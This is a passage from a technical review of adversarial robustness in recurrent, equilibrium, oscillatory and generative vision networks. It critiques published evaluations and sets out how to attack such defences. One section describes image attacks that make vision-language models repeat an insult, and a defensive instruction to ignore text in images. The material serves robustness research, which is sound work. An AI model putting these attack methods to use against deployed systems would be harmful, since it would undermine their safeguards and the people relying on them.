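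The evidence that recurrence makes a network resemble the brain is better. Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, modelled human brain activity during the first 300 milliseconds after an image appeared. Recurrent networks captured this activity clearly better than feedforward networks with the same number of parameters. "Virtual cooling" experiments, which interfere with chosen connections in the trained model, indicated that both lateral and top-down connections mattered. These results do not show whether those connections protect against noise or attacks.

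### Forty networks in four conditions

The most careful comparison so far is by Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory robustness through top-down feedback and neural stochasticity in recurrent vision models*. All their networks have three convolutional layers with lateral connections, so the only recurrence that varies is top-down. At time t, layer ℓ computes

hₜ(ℓ) = tanh(W ∗ hₜ(ℓ−1) + U ∗ hₜ₋₁(ℓ))

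Here ∗ is convolution, W holds the bottom-up weights and U the lateral ones. The function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Networks with feedback replace the first layer's computation with three steps:

b = tanh(W ∗ x + U ∗ hₜ₋₁(1))

d = Upsample(hₜ₋₁(3))

hₜ(1) = tanh(V ∗ [b, d])

The network enlarges the top layer's activity to the size of the first layer, stacks it with the bottom-up signal, and merges the two with a further convolution, V. Training determines what V does. Unlike Predify, the network has no built-in prediction errors and is not explicitly trained to reconstruct anything.

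The second variable is dropout, a common training method that silences units at random. Greco and colleagues used it as a crude model of the variability of real neurons, silencing each unit with a probability of 0.5 at every layer and time step. They trained ten copies of the network for each of the four combinations of feedback (present or absent) and dropout (on or off), using clean CIFAR-10 images and ten time steps. The loss counted errors at every step, which rewarded correct answers at early steps.

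Networks with feedback had 1,590,602 parameters and those without had 1,570,522, a difference of 1.3%. Greco and colleagues matched the sizes by giving the networks without feedback wider layers, with 80, 160 and 288 features instead of 64, 128 and 256. This is a fair way to match size, but the networks still differ in other ways. About 28% of the feedback network's parameters are in the top-down pathway, which leaves fewer for the rest of the network. The merging step also adds a fourth convolution to the path from image to answer, even at the first time step, when no feedback has arrived. A further set of networks that kept V but received zeros from above would separate the effect of this extra layer from that of the feedback.

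### Gaussian noise

Greco and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to between 5% and 95% of the pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1. Without dropout, the networks with feedback did worse than those without feedback, but the networks with both feedback and dropout did best of all.

Whether feedback helped or hurt depended on how the network was trained, so a study that used only one training method would have drawn too general a conclusion. Greco and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier work found limited benefits, because none of the ten earlier studies they list used dropout or anything comparable. Outside that list, they mention a more complex network that used dropout and benefited from feedback, but on tasks other than image classification. Their explanation doesn't fit every case, since the top-down network of Spoerer and colleagues is on the list and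 handled noise better than its feedforward controls.

Recurrent networks can also exploit the noise test, because Greco and colleagues drew new noise at each time step. A network that averages its input over ten steps reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.8/√10, or about 0.25, though clipping the pixels to the valid range makes the real gain smaller. Lateral connections can do this averaging, and all forty networks have them, so it doesn't explain the differences between conditions. But the noise results are weak evidence about resistance to attacks, because an adversarial perturbation stays the same at every step and averaging over time can't remove it.

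The two kinds of test are easy to confuse because some researchers use the same word for both. *Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain*, which studies networks that locate grasp points on objects, uses "adversarial images" for images with added Gaussian noise.

### The transferred attack

Dropout also mattered when Greco and colleagues tested the networks with adversarial attacks. They found no evidence that feedback alone made the networks robust, but feedback combined with dropout made them markedly more resistant.

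The attack was FGSM, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.05, or about 2.6/255 to 12.8/255. Greco and colleagues computed it on a separate two-layer CNN, not on the networks under test. They trained this CNN for 20 epochs, reaching 71.26% test accuracy, and took one gradient step on it for each image. They then showed the resulting image to the recurrent networks at all ten time steps.

Every network received the same altered images, and the attack used none of their gradients, so gradient masking cannot have produced the differences between them. Unlike random noise, the perturbations were structured, because they were based on features that another trained network used. The result is decent evidence that feedback with dropout helps a network tolerate a fixed, structured disturbance.

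Resistance to transferred attacks is very weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who can use the model's own gradients. A transferred perturbation may fail because the target is robust, or because the target relies on different features from the source. The source model here was small, had no recurrence, and misclassified almost 29% of the clean images. In the two-number loop from the introduction, a transferred attack achieved less than half of what the best attack could, even though the source was the same network with its loop removed. A different, weaker source could leave a much larger gap.

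The preprint of August 2025 describes no white-box attack, although one would be easy to run. Training already backpropagates through all ten time steps, and PGD could compute gradients for the pixels in the same way. The tester should sum the loss over all steps, check that saturated tanh units are not setting gradients to zero, and average over several draws if dropout stays on.

Differences between the four conditions are more likely to show at a perturbation budget of 1/255 or 2/255 than at the usual 8/255, where undefended networks score about zero.

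### Low-dimensional activity as an explanation

Greco and colleagues explain their results by the shape of the networks' activity. Dropout stops units from depending too closely on one another, but makes their activity more erratic. Feedback then uses high-level information from the top layer to keep the activity near a low-dimensional surface.

They estimated the number of dimensions, d, from each image's two nearest neighbours in the space of first-layer activity. If μ is the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first, and F(μ) is the share of images with a ratio below μ, then

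−log(1 − F(μ)) = d · log μ

The median ratio is 2 along a line but only 1.07 in ten dimensions, because there are so many directions in which to find a neighbour at almost the same distance.

Bottom-up activity had markedly more dimensions with dropout and no feedback than in any other condition. With both dropout and feedback, merging in the top-down signal reduced the number of dimensions on clean, noisy and attacked images. With feedback but no dropout, merging reduced it only on noisy images.

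Low dimensionality cannot fully explain robustness to noise. On noisy images, feedback networks trained with dropout were more accurate than those trained without it, even though their merged activity had more dimensions. Low dimensionality also would not stop a white-box attacker, who can push the activity along the low-dimensional surface towards another class.

### Robustness that remains with the loops switched off

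Feedback can also change a network during training and contribute little afterwards. In *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019) added lateral connections and three top-down loops to VGG16 and trained it with four passes through the loops. They then tested it with the loops on and off. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

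| Test | Plain VGG16 | Loops off | Loops on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 50% | 12.98 | 17.97 | 18.20 |
| FGSM, 30% | 42.54 | 47.25 | 47.92 |
| Occlusion | 34.50 | 50.01 | 50.72 |

With the feedback loops turned off, the network kept 87% of its gain under FGSM and about 96% in the other two tests. This control, which CNN-F's evaluation lacked, indicates that most of the benefit here came from training.

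Yan and colleagues tested lateral and top-down connections separately only with Gaussian noise. At the 50% level, a network with only lateral connections scored 15.11% with its loops off and 16.01% with them on. A network with only top-down connections scored 11.29% with its loops off and 16.09% with them on. The top-down network therefore depended on its feedback, and it did worse than plain VGG16 when the feedback was off.

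The FGSM result is hard to interpret because the paper does not state which network supplied the gradients. Plain VGG16 has no defence, so its score of 42.54% suggests a weak attack. A gain of five points under such an attack is weak evidence of worst-case robustness.

### Deep Feedback Models

*Deep Feedback Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025) runs a network five times, adding part of its output to the image as extra input channels for the next pass. In the basic version, the passes have decreasing weights of 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, which keeps the loop stable.

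Calhas and Oliveira tested noise, other corruptions and small training sets, but no adversarial attacks. On small ImageNet pictures without noise, the feedback network scored 41.83% and the feedforward network 36.31%. At the highest noise level, the scores were 27.80% and 26.04%. The feedback network was more accurate at every noise level, but it lost 14 points to noise while the feedforward network lost 10. Calhas and Oliveira attribute the narrowing gap to both networks approaching random guessing, which is unconvincing because guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. They also added noise during training, so this experiment does not test how the networks handle disturbances absent from training.

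Their medical-image experiments used clean training images and a better control, which was the same network run for the same number of passes with the feedback set to zero. Across five uncorrupted datasets, the network performed almost identically on average with and without feedback. On corrupted retina images, feedback helped with seven of eight corruptions, mostly by small amounts. The exception was Gaussian noise, where the full model scored 0.691 (1 is perfect), the version without feedback 0.692 and an ordinary ResNet-50 0.701.

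## Networks that settle or oscillate before they answer

The feedback networks discussed so far run their loops for a fixed number of steps, usually between two and fifteen. Other networks run until their activity stops changing and take their answer from that final state. Their designers hope that settling will help them resist attacks, because if many nearby starting points lead to the same final state, a small perturbation should not change the answer.

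### Two attractors and the boundary between them

An attractor is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. The starting states that lead to it form its basin. Take a network with a single unit, whose activity h changes over time at the rate

dh/dt = h − h³

The activity can rest at −1, 0 or 1, but only −1 and 1 are attractors. Activity that starts slightly above zero rises to 1, and activity that starts slightly below falls to −1. If an image sets the starting activity x, the network can classify it as "boot" when the activity ends near 1 and "sandal" when it ends near −1.

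Suppose a picture of a boot gives x = 0.3. After five units of time, the activity reaches 0.9998. If an attacker lowers x to 0.2, the activity reaches 0.9995, so the dynamics have shrunk a change of 0.1 to 0.0003. If the attacker lowers x to −0.01, the activity reaches −0.83 and is still falling, and the network classifies the picture as a sandal.

The attacker therefore has to move x by slightly more than 0.3, the same amount needed to fool a classifier that skipped the dynamics and reported the sign of x. Settling removes the effect of pushes that would not have changed the answer and amplifies those that cross the boundary. Robustness depends on how far images lie from the boundary, and stability inside each basin does not increase that distance.

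Settling makes the boundary harder to find with gradients. At x = 0.3, the derivative of the final activity with respect to x is about 0.0017 after five units of time and 0.00000008 after ten. As with the saturated sigmoid, the gradient shrinks towards zero, but the same inputs still produce the wrong answer.

In many networks the image also keeps driving the activity as it settles, so an attack moves the attractor itself. Velarde, Makse and Parra (2023), in *Architecture of the brain's visual system enhances network stability and performance*, analyse linear feedback networks of the form

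hₜ = x·e + M hₜ₋₁

where x is the constant input, e directs it to the first layer, and M holds the connections. The activity converges if every eigenvalue of M has an absolute value below 1. They find that transmission delays and long-range feedback favour stability, and report that feedback made CIFAR-10 classification more robust to noise.

But stability in this sense means only that the settled activity does not depend on the starting state. A stable network can still amplify a perturbation of its input. With one unit and M = 0.9, the activity settles at 10 times the input x, so a change of 0.01 in the input changes the settled activity by 0.1.

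### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) replaces a stack of layers with a single layer f, and its output is a fixed point of that layer:

z* = f(z*; x)

A numerical solver looks for z* directly instead of applying f over and over. To train the network, or to attack it, one needs to know how z* changes with the image. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives the implicit gradient:

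dz*/dx = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x

Here I is the identity matrix, and the derivatives on the right are evaluated at z*. The formula uses only the final state, which saves memory because the solver's intermediate steps don't have to be stored.

The formula is correct only if the solver has reached a fixed point. For the unit above, f = 0.9z + x, and the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the solver instead applies f only eight times from zero, the output is about 5.7x and the true derivative is about 5.7. The attacker still gets the right sign with one unit, but with thousands of units the error varies by direction, and the computed gradient may point in a direction that is useless to the attacker.

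*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) notes that several earlier evaluations of DEQs used inexact gradients. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, measured how misleading such gradients can be. They trained DEQs on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255. In one version, the solver ran for only eight iterations and remained far from a fixed point, with the gap between z and f(z) staying above 75% of the size of f(z).

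| Attack on the unconverged DEQ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD, 10 steps, implicit gradient | 79.97% |
| PGD, 10 steps, gradient from unrolling | 37.07% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, gradient from unrolling | 36.39% |
| Square Attack, no gradient | 5.95% |

When the attack used the implicit gradient, the network was more accurate on the attacked images than on clean ones, probably because it had been trained on adversarial examples made with the same faulty gradient. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

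The network reached a fixed point when it was given more solver iterations or trained with unrolled gradients. Even then, the solver's intermediate states looked more robust than its final state. In a model with 50 iterations, accuracy under an attack on the final state was 37.77% using that state, but 75.25% if the defender stopped the solver early and used an intermediate state. The intermediate states looked more robust because the attack's gradient was computed at the final state and contained no information about them.

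Yang and colleagues therefore estimated gradients at intermediate states of the forward pass. One method solves for the gradient alongside the forward pass, using the current state in place of z*. The other unrolls a few steps from an intermediate state. The best attack based on these estimates cut the accuracy of the early answer from 75.25% to 12.44%.

The defence that held up best averaged all the intermediate states. The table compares this defence with ordinary residual networks of similar size. Every network in the table had adversarial training.

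| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| DEQ, large | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| DEQ, extra large | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Based on the lower attack score in each row, the DEQs are about one point and half a point behind the residual networks. For both DEQs, ten steps of PGD reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack, which is normally a much stronger test. Yang and colleagues think AutoAttack overfits to the gradient at one state. The DEQ scores are therefore probably looser upper bounds on robustness than the residual networks' scores.

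A DEQ with ordinary training scored 92.53% on clean images and 0% under PGD, so the attractor gave no measurable protection by itself. The attractor may still help when combined with adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that controlling the intermediate states during adversarial training makes DEQs more robust than strong feedforward baselines.

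### Neural ODEs and their solvers

In a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), activity changes continuously, as in the single unit with two attractors, but the equation is learned. A numerical solver computes the state at a chosen time.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one behind CNN-F, built a block from two groups of units. The weights from one group to the other are the negative of the weights back. They proved that the block is Lyapunov stable, meaning that for any tolerance δ there is a radius such that inputs that differ by less than that radius produce outputs that differ by less than δ, however long the block runs.

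The theorem doesn't give the size of the radius, so it doesn't guarantee robustness at any particular attack budget. The proof also requires a little damping, but the experiments set damping to zero by default. Without damping, a linear version of the block only rotates the activity, so a perturbation stays the same size.

The team tested the design on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031. TRADES, in the last row, is a variant of adversarial training. The CW attack uses a loss based on differences between class scores, and SPSA needs no gradient.

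| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, first layer stabilised | Ordinary | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| All blocks stabilised | Ordinary | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| ResNet-10 | TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

In further tests, Huang and colleagues traced much of the apparent robustness under PGD to the solver. An adaptive solver picks the size of each step from an estimate of its own error, so changing the image also changes the steps. Networks with the stabilised block scored 0% under PGD with a fixed-step solver, but between 57.68% and 71.20% across nine settings of adaptive solvers. An ordinary neural ODE, without the stabilised block, also went from 0% to as much as 42.69% when the solver was adaptive. The stability theorem therefore can't have produced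 the high scores.

The step sizes are probably not the whole explanation either. The CW attack succeeded even though it presumably also took its gradients through the adaptive solver, which suggests that PGD's cross-entropy loss was part of the problem. Because the team trained a separate network for each solver, a cleaner test would train one network with an adaptive solver and attack it using gradients from fixed steps.

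### Nine defences that iterate at test time

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine defences that run an optimisation or other loop on each test image. All nine had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported. In four cases, the loop weakened an already robust network. Four of the nine defences are close to the ideas considered here. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control.

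| Defence | What the loop does | Reported | Re-evaluated | Same network, no loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | Settles towards a stable equilibrium | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Anti-adversary | Changes the image to raise confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Closed-loop control | Pulls each layer towards its natural activity | 50% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Denoising purification | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0% |

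The stable neural ODE sits on top of an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers attacked that classifier with AutoAttack and transferred the resulting images to the full model. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which happens often against a robust classifier, so most of the transferred images were clean. Croce and colleagues transferred the unsuccessful perturbations too, using Auto-PGD to maximize the loss. Measured accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%. The RobustBench entry with a settling block has the same pattern of scores.

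The anti-adversary defence behaves like the unit with two attractors. It pushes each image further into the class the network already predicts, without moving the decision boundary. An attack that used only the predicted labels was equally effective with and without the defence.

Closed-loop control is the closest of the nine defenses to the pull-back hypothesis. It fits a low-dimensional surface to each layer's natural activity, then moves a test image's activity closer to that surface. Its designers argued that attacking the full system was infeasible. Croce and colleagues rebuilt it and measured 34.5% accuracy when they computed the attack without the loop. Accuracy fell to 9.5% when they took gradients through only the final pass, treating the adjustments as constants, and to 5.6% when they used Auto-PGD.

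With denoising purification, a classifier that has no defence of its own still classifies a third of the images correctly under attack. This is the best evidence in this group that a loop can help. But the attack used only ten steps, the defence needs 176 times the computation of the plain classifier, and it relies on a learned model of images rather than on stability.

Croce and colleagues advise testers to transfer attacks from the network without the loop, add black-box attacks, and then design a custom attack for the specific defence. If the custom attack is weaker than the transferred one, the tester should keep working on it.

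### Oscillatory predictive learning

Oscillators are another way to make units align with one another. They can also mask gradients. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) attributes the robustness of one of its oscillating neurons to gradients so steep that they vanish or explode.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) makes a far stronger claim, reporting 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, with no adversarial examples in training. The RobustBench record of 73.71% was set with adversarial training and about 358 times as much training computation. If the new figure held up, it would be the strongest evidence yet that a brain-inspired design can replace adversarial training.

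The method, oscillatory predictive learning (OPL), uses a type of unit that Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*. Each unit is an arrow of length 1, which in two dimensions is just an angle on a circle. At every step the arrow xᵢ turns:

xᵢ ← normalise( xᵢ + γ [ Ωxᵢ + Proj( yᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ ) ] )

Ω rotates the arrow at its own speed, yᵢ is the input from the image, Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its coupling to a neighbour, and γ is the step size. Proj keeps only the part at right angles to the arrow, and normalising restores the arrow's length to 1. The output depends on the arrows' directions relative to one another.

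Two arrows at 0° and 60°, with a coupling of 0.5, a step size of 1, and no rotation or drive, turn to about 23° and 37° after one step. If an attack disturbs a single arrow, its neighbours pull it back towards them. But if the attack turns a whole neighbourhood together, the arrows stay aligned with one another and the coupling does not correct the change. A white-box attacker can search for such perturbations.

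OPL stacks three blocks of oscillators, each running for three steps. The network first learns without labels, using a method called X-PhiNet, to predict the features of one altered view of an image from another. It then learns to classify images.

| Network | Clean | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with X-PhiNet | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillators alone | 84.99% | 64.98% |
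| Oscillators with X-PhiNet (OPL) | 86.81% | 76.63% |

Most of the effect comes from the oscillators. On CIFAR-100, OPL scored 50.44% at the same budget. The arrows start in random directions, so Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks. It runs two forms of Auto-PGD and averages each gradient over 20 draws.

Some further checks are reassuring. More PGD steps lowered accuracy, from 79.80% after 10 steps to 76.10% after 100, and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks, leaving accuracy at 81.81%. But PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced OPL's accuracy to 70.59%, so an attacker who knew nothing about the oscillators did more damage than one with full access to them. The oscillators without X-PhiNet showed the reverse, with 67.05% accuracy under transfer and 64.98% under AutoAttack.

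This is one of the standard signs of gradient masking, and thermometer encoding showed it too, before BPDA removed most of its apparent robustness. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower their figure. 70.59% is already a better upper bound than the headline figure. Counting only the images the model classifies correctly under both attacks would lower it further, possibly to about 60% if the two attacks succeed on mostly different images.

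The robustness also depends heavily on the dimension of the arrows. Using four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional arrows are so tightly coupled that individual features can't follow the attacker's gradient, while four dimensions leave room for the perturbation. Two-dimensional arrows could equally make the gradient hard to use. Transferring an attack made on the four-dimensional network to the two-dimensional one would help distinguish between these explanations.

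Settling doesn't seem to explain the robustness. Going from three steps per block to five lowered clean accuracy to 65.36% and robust accuracy to 54.05%, but a network that relied on reaching an attractor should benefit from more time. The appendix also lists two runs with identical settings that scored 75.85% and 30.13%. Either the runs differed in some way that isn't listed, or the robustness can largely disappear from one training run to the next.

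None of the reported attacks targets the oscillations. Averaging over random starts deals only with the randomness, which hardly matters, since a version with fixed starting directions scored 76.81%. That version is the obvious one to test with the full AutoAttack, because the results would be directly comparable with RobustBench. An adaptive attack could start from the transferred perturbation, take gradients on a copy with weaker coupling or fewer steps, and use a loss that moves the arrows' relative directions towards those of another class. Habibi and colleagues varied only the number of attack steps, not the perturbation budget.

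### Longer reasoning in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, can also spend more computation before they answer. Earlier work found that longer reasoning made language models more resistant to text attacks. Longer reasoning helped much less with attacked images. For one of OpenAI's reasoning models, the attacker's success rate fell only from 46% to 39%.

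In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra computation helps only when the model's training data resembles parts of the attacked data, as it does after adversarial training. In one experiment, they used PGD with a budget of 16/255 to make three models repeat an insult written in the image. They then added an instruction to ignore any text in the image. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps, where a higher loss means the attacker is further from the goal.

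| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model that was already the most robust. These results are averages of two runs and measure loss rather than accuracy, but the same pattern appeared in a larger reasoning model, where longer reasoning added little robustness until McDonald and colleagues retrained the image encoder on adversarial examples.

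This mechanism differs from recurrence in a vision network. A recurrent network revises its visual features on every pass, without being instructed to. In a typical vision-language model, the encoder processes the image once, and the extra computation goes into generating text from the resulting features. If the attack has corrupted those features, they provide little reliable information for further reasoning. In one example, the task was to identify a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent, and gave the wrong answer.

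## Recognition by reconstructing the image: analysis by synthesis and sparse coding

In analysis by synthesis, a model recognises an image by trying to reproduce it. The model has a generator for each class, searches for the settings that make each generator's output match the image most closely, and picks the class with the best match. This makes it a generative classifier, one that models what the images of each class look like. (CNN-F can be interpreted as one too, but it runs its generator once from a first guess and does not search separately for each class.)

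An ordinary classifier can rely on any pattern that happened to separate the classes in training, including patterns that people don't notice. A generative classifier compares the whole image with its reconstructions, so an attacker should have to make a picture of a 3 look more like an 8 to fool it.

### One generator for each digit

The best-known model of this kind is ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis". Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code z, and a generator, which turns a code back into an image. If G_c(z) is the image that the generator for class c makes from z, the score of that class is

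ℓ_c(x) = max_z [ −‖x − G_c(z)‖² / 2σ² − ‖z‖² / 2 ] + constant

The first term penalises a poor match, the second penalises unusual codes, and σ sets the balance between them. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

An encoder would find a code quickly, but it is an ordinary feedforward network that an attacker could fool. Schott and colleagues therefore used the encoders only in training. At test time, ABS finds the code by search:

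1. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random codes and keeps the one with the best score.
2. It improves that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. It compares the ten final scores and converts them into probabilities:

p(c | x) = (e^(αℓ_c) + η) / Σₖ (e^(αℓₖ) + η)

The constant α scales the scores. The small constant η gives every digit a probability of about 10% when no generator can reproduce the image, because all ten exponentials are then tiny. Schott and colleagues tested this by starting from random noise and adjusting it to maximise the confidence in one digit. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both gave confident answers for unrecognisable images, but ABS did not.

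### A lower bound on the attacker's task

The scores depend on distances between images, which makes it possible to estimate how far an attacker must move an image. Ignore the penalty on unusual codes, and suppose the correct generator's best reconstruction is at an L2 distance r from the image, while the closest image any other generator can make is at distance d. A perturbation of size ε increases the first distance by at most ε and reduces the second by at most ε. The answer therefore cannot change while r + ε < d − ε, or

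ε < (d − r) / 2

If the closest image that the generator for "3" can produce is at distance 4 from the input, and the closest that the generator for "8" can produce is at distance 6, no perturbation smaller than 1 can change the model's classification from 3 to 8.

With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average bound of 0.690 over the MNIST test images. An earlier method with a mathematical guarantee had reached 0.48. The bound for ABS is an estimate, because it assumes the search found the smallest possible d. If the search missed a better "8", the true bound is lower.

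### The attacks on ABS

The search makes ABS awkward to attack with gradients, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give it an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients numerically, transferred attacks from other networks, and ran attacks that use only the model's decisions. One of these, the Boundary Attack, starts from an image the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

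They also designed an attack for ABS, called Latent Descent. It finds the wrong class with the highest score, moves the image 1% of the way towards that class's reconstruction, and repeats this until the answer changes. It then moves the image back towards the original as far as it can while the answer stays wrong.

The table gives accuracy under each norm, counting an image as correct only if every attack on it failed. CNN-F's evaluation did not use this strict count. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. "Binary" means that the model first rounds every pixel to black or white.

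| Norm and budget | Ordinary CNN | Binary CNN | Adversarial training (L∞) | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| L∞, 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| L0, 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

ABS did far better than the other models under L2, the norm it uses to measure reconstruction errors. Its 8% score under L∞ is less surprising given that changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a perturbation with an L2 size of 8.4, over five times the L2 budget. Much of Binary ABS's L∞ score comes from the rounding, since rounding alone raises the ordinary CNN's score from 0% to 64%.

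The adversarially trained network was robust mainly under the norm used in its training. Its designers had reported that half of the images needed an L2 perturbation larger than 5, but the Boundary Attack reduced the median to 1.4. The median for ABS, over all attacks, was 2.3.

The ABS result is only as reliable as the attacks used to test it. The custom Latent Descent attack left 85% accuracy under L2, so it was slightly weaker than the general Boundary Attack, which left 83%. Latent Descent could be improved by using the gradient of the score. At the best code z*, small changes in the code have no first-order effect on the score, so this gradient is (G_c(z*) − x)/σ². The direction that most quickly favours a wrong class c over the true class y is therefore G_c − G_y, but Latent Descent moves towards G_c and ignores G_y. PGD along G_c − G_y would need no gradient through the search for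 z* and would be a natural next test.

Still, the L2 result has better support than most claims of this kind. It held up against attacks that use no gradients, the estimated lower bound also supports it, and a later team's attacks left accuracy at a similar level, 83%.

### Why digits are an easy case

ABS scales poorly because it needs a separate generator and search for every class. It also needs good generators. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

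Better generators may not be enough. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) used flow models, which assign an exact probability to every image, as classifiers. Their CIFAR-10 model needed about 3.5 bits per pixel value, or more than 10,000 bits per image. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to can save at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), so a generator trained to make real images probable loses almost nothing by ignoring the class. With this training alone, the model's accuracy was 56.8%. Adding a classification loss and changing how the model represents the class raised it to 84.0%.

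On MNIST, the class determines most of the pixels, but a CIFAR-10 label such as "cat" doesn't specify where the cat is, how it sits or what is behind it. To check that this was the problem, Fetaya and colleagues placed MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its probabilities failed in the same way as on CIFAR-10.

The failure appears when one image is gradually blended into another from a different class. A good generator should assign the blends low probability. Fetaya and colleagues set a probability threshold below which the model rejected an image as unreal. The model accepted every blend for only 0.5% of pairs on MNIST, but for 100% of pairs on CIFAR-10, where the blends were on average slightly more probable than real images. An attacker can thus move from one class to another without the model rejecting any of the images.

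A version of the Boundary Attack modified to also avoid rejection succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image within an L2 budget of 33/255. On MNIST it never succeeded, even with a budget of 1.5, but this result overstates the model's robustness, because the ordinary Boundary Attack, which was not designed to avoid rejection, had succeeded without being rejected on 36% to 43% of MNIST images. The modified attack was weaker because the model had to accept every image along its path as real.

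Fetaya and colleagues also proved that even a nearly perfect generator cannot guarantee robustness. Their proof uses the fact that, in high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 fills only 0.007% of a ball of radius 1.1. A model can therefore be wrong throughout the inner ball and still describe the data almost perfectly, yet every point in the outer shell is within 0.1 of the inner ball. In their construction, an attacker can move almost half of all data points into such a region, where the model is confidently wrong and assigns the points a higher probability than before.

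### A generative classifier that failed

In 2019, Li and colleagues claimed that a generative classifier was robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each class, an encoder turns the image into a distribution over codes, from which the model draws ten codes at random. Two decoders then reconstruct the image and the label from each code. The class's score combines four terms, including the errors in the reconstructed image and label.

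In the original evaluation, an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.5 did not reduce accuracy on MNIST to zero. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with that budget can turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried random perturbations. After a few thousand attempts per image, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%, partly because the model's randomness made it misclassify even a clean digit 5% to 10% of the time. They then compared the four terms and found that only the label error differed much between classes, so they attacked that term with PGD, using 100 codes per step to average out the randomness. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, and CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

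The defence also included a detector for suspicious outputs, but it caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, the model worked on features from a pretrained VGG network rather than on the image itself. Tramèr and colleagues therefore changed each image until its VGG features matched those of a clean image from another class. This fooled the classifier and the detector every time.

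Image reconstruction, the part that was supposed to provide robustness, hardly affected this model's decisions. The attacks exploited the label decoder and the VGG features. ABS has neither, so the attacks do not show that it is vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues, one of whom helped design ABS, leave it to readers to find out whether the attacks carry over to it.

### Sparse coding and lateral competition

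Sparse coding also represents an image by reconstructing it, but with one set of small features shared by all classes. It is a theory of the primary visual cortex as well as an algorithm. Given a dictionary Φ, whose columns are the features, the network looks for activities a that minimise

½‖x − Φa‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute activities, which keeps most of them at zero.

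The locally competitive algorithm finds these activities through lateral inhibition. Each unit has an internal state u, which changes according to

τ du/dt = −u + Φᵀx − (ΦᵀΦ − I)a

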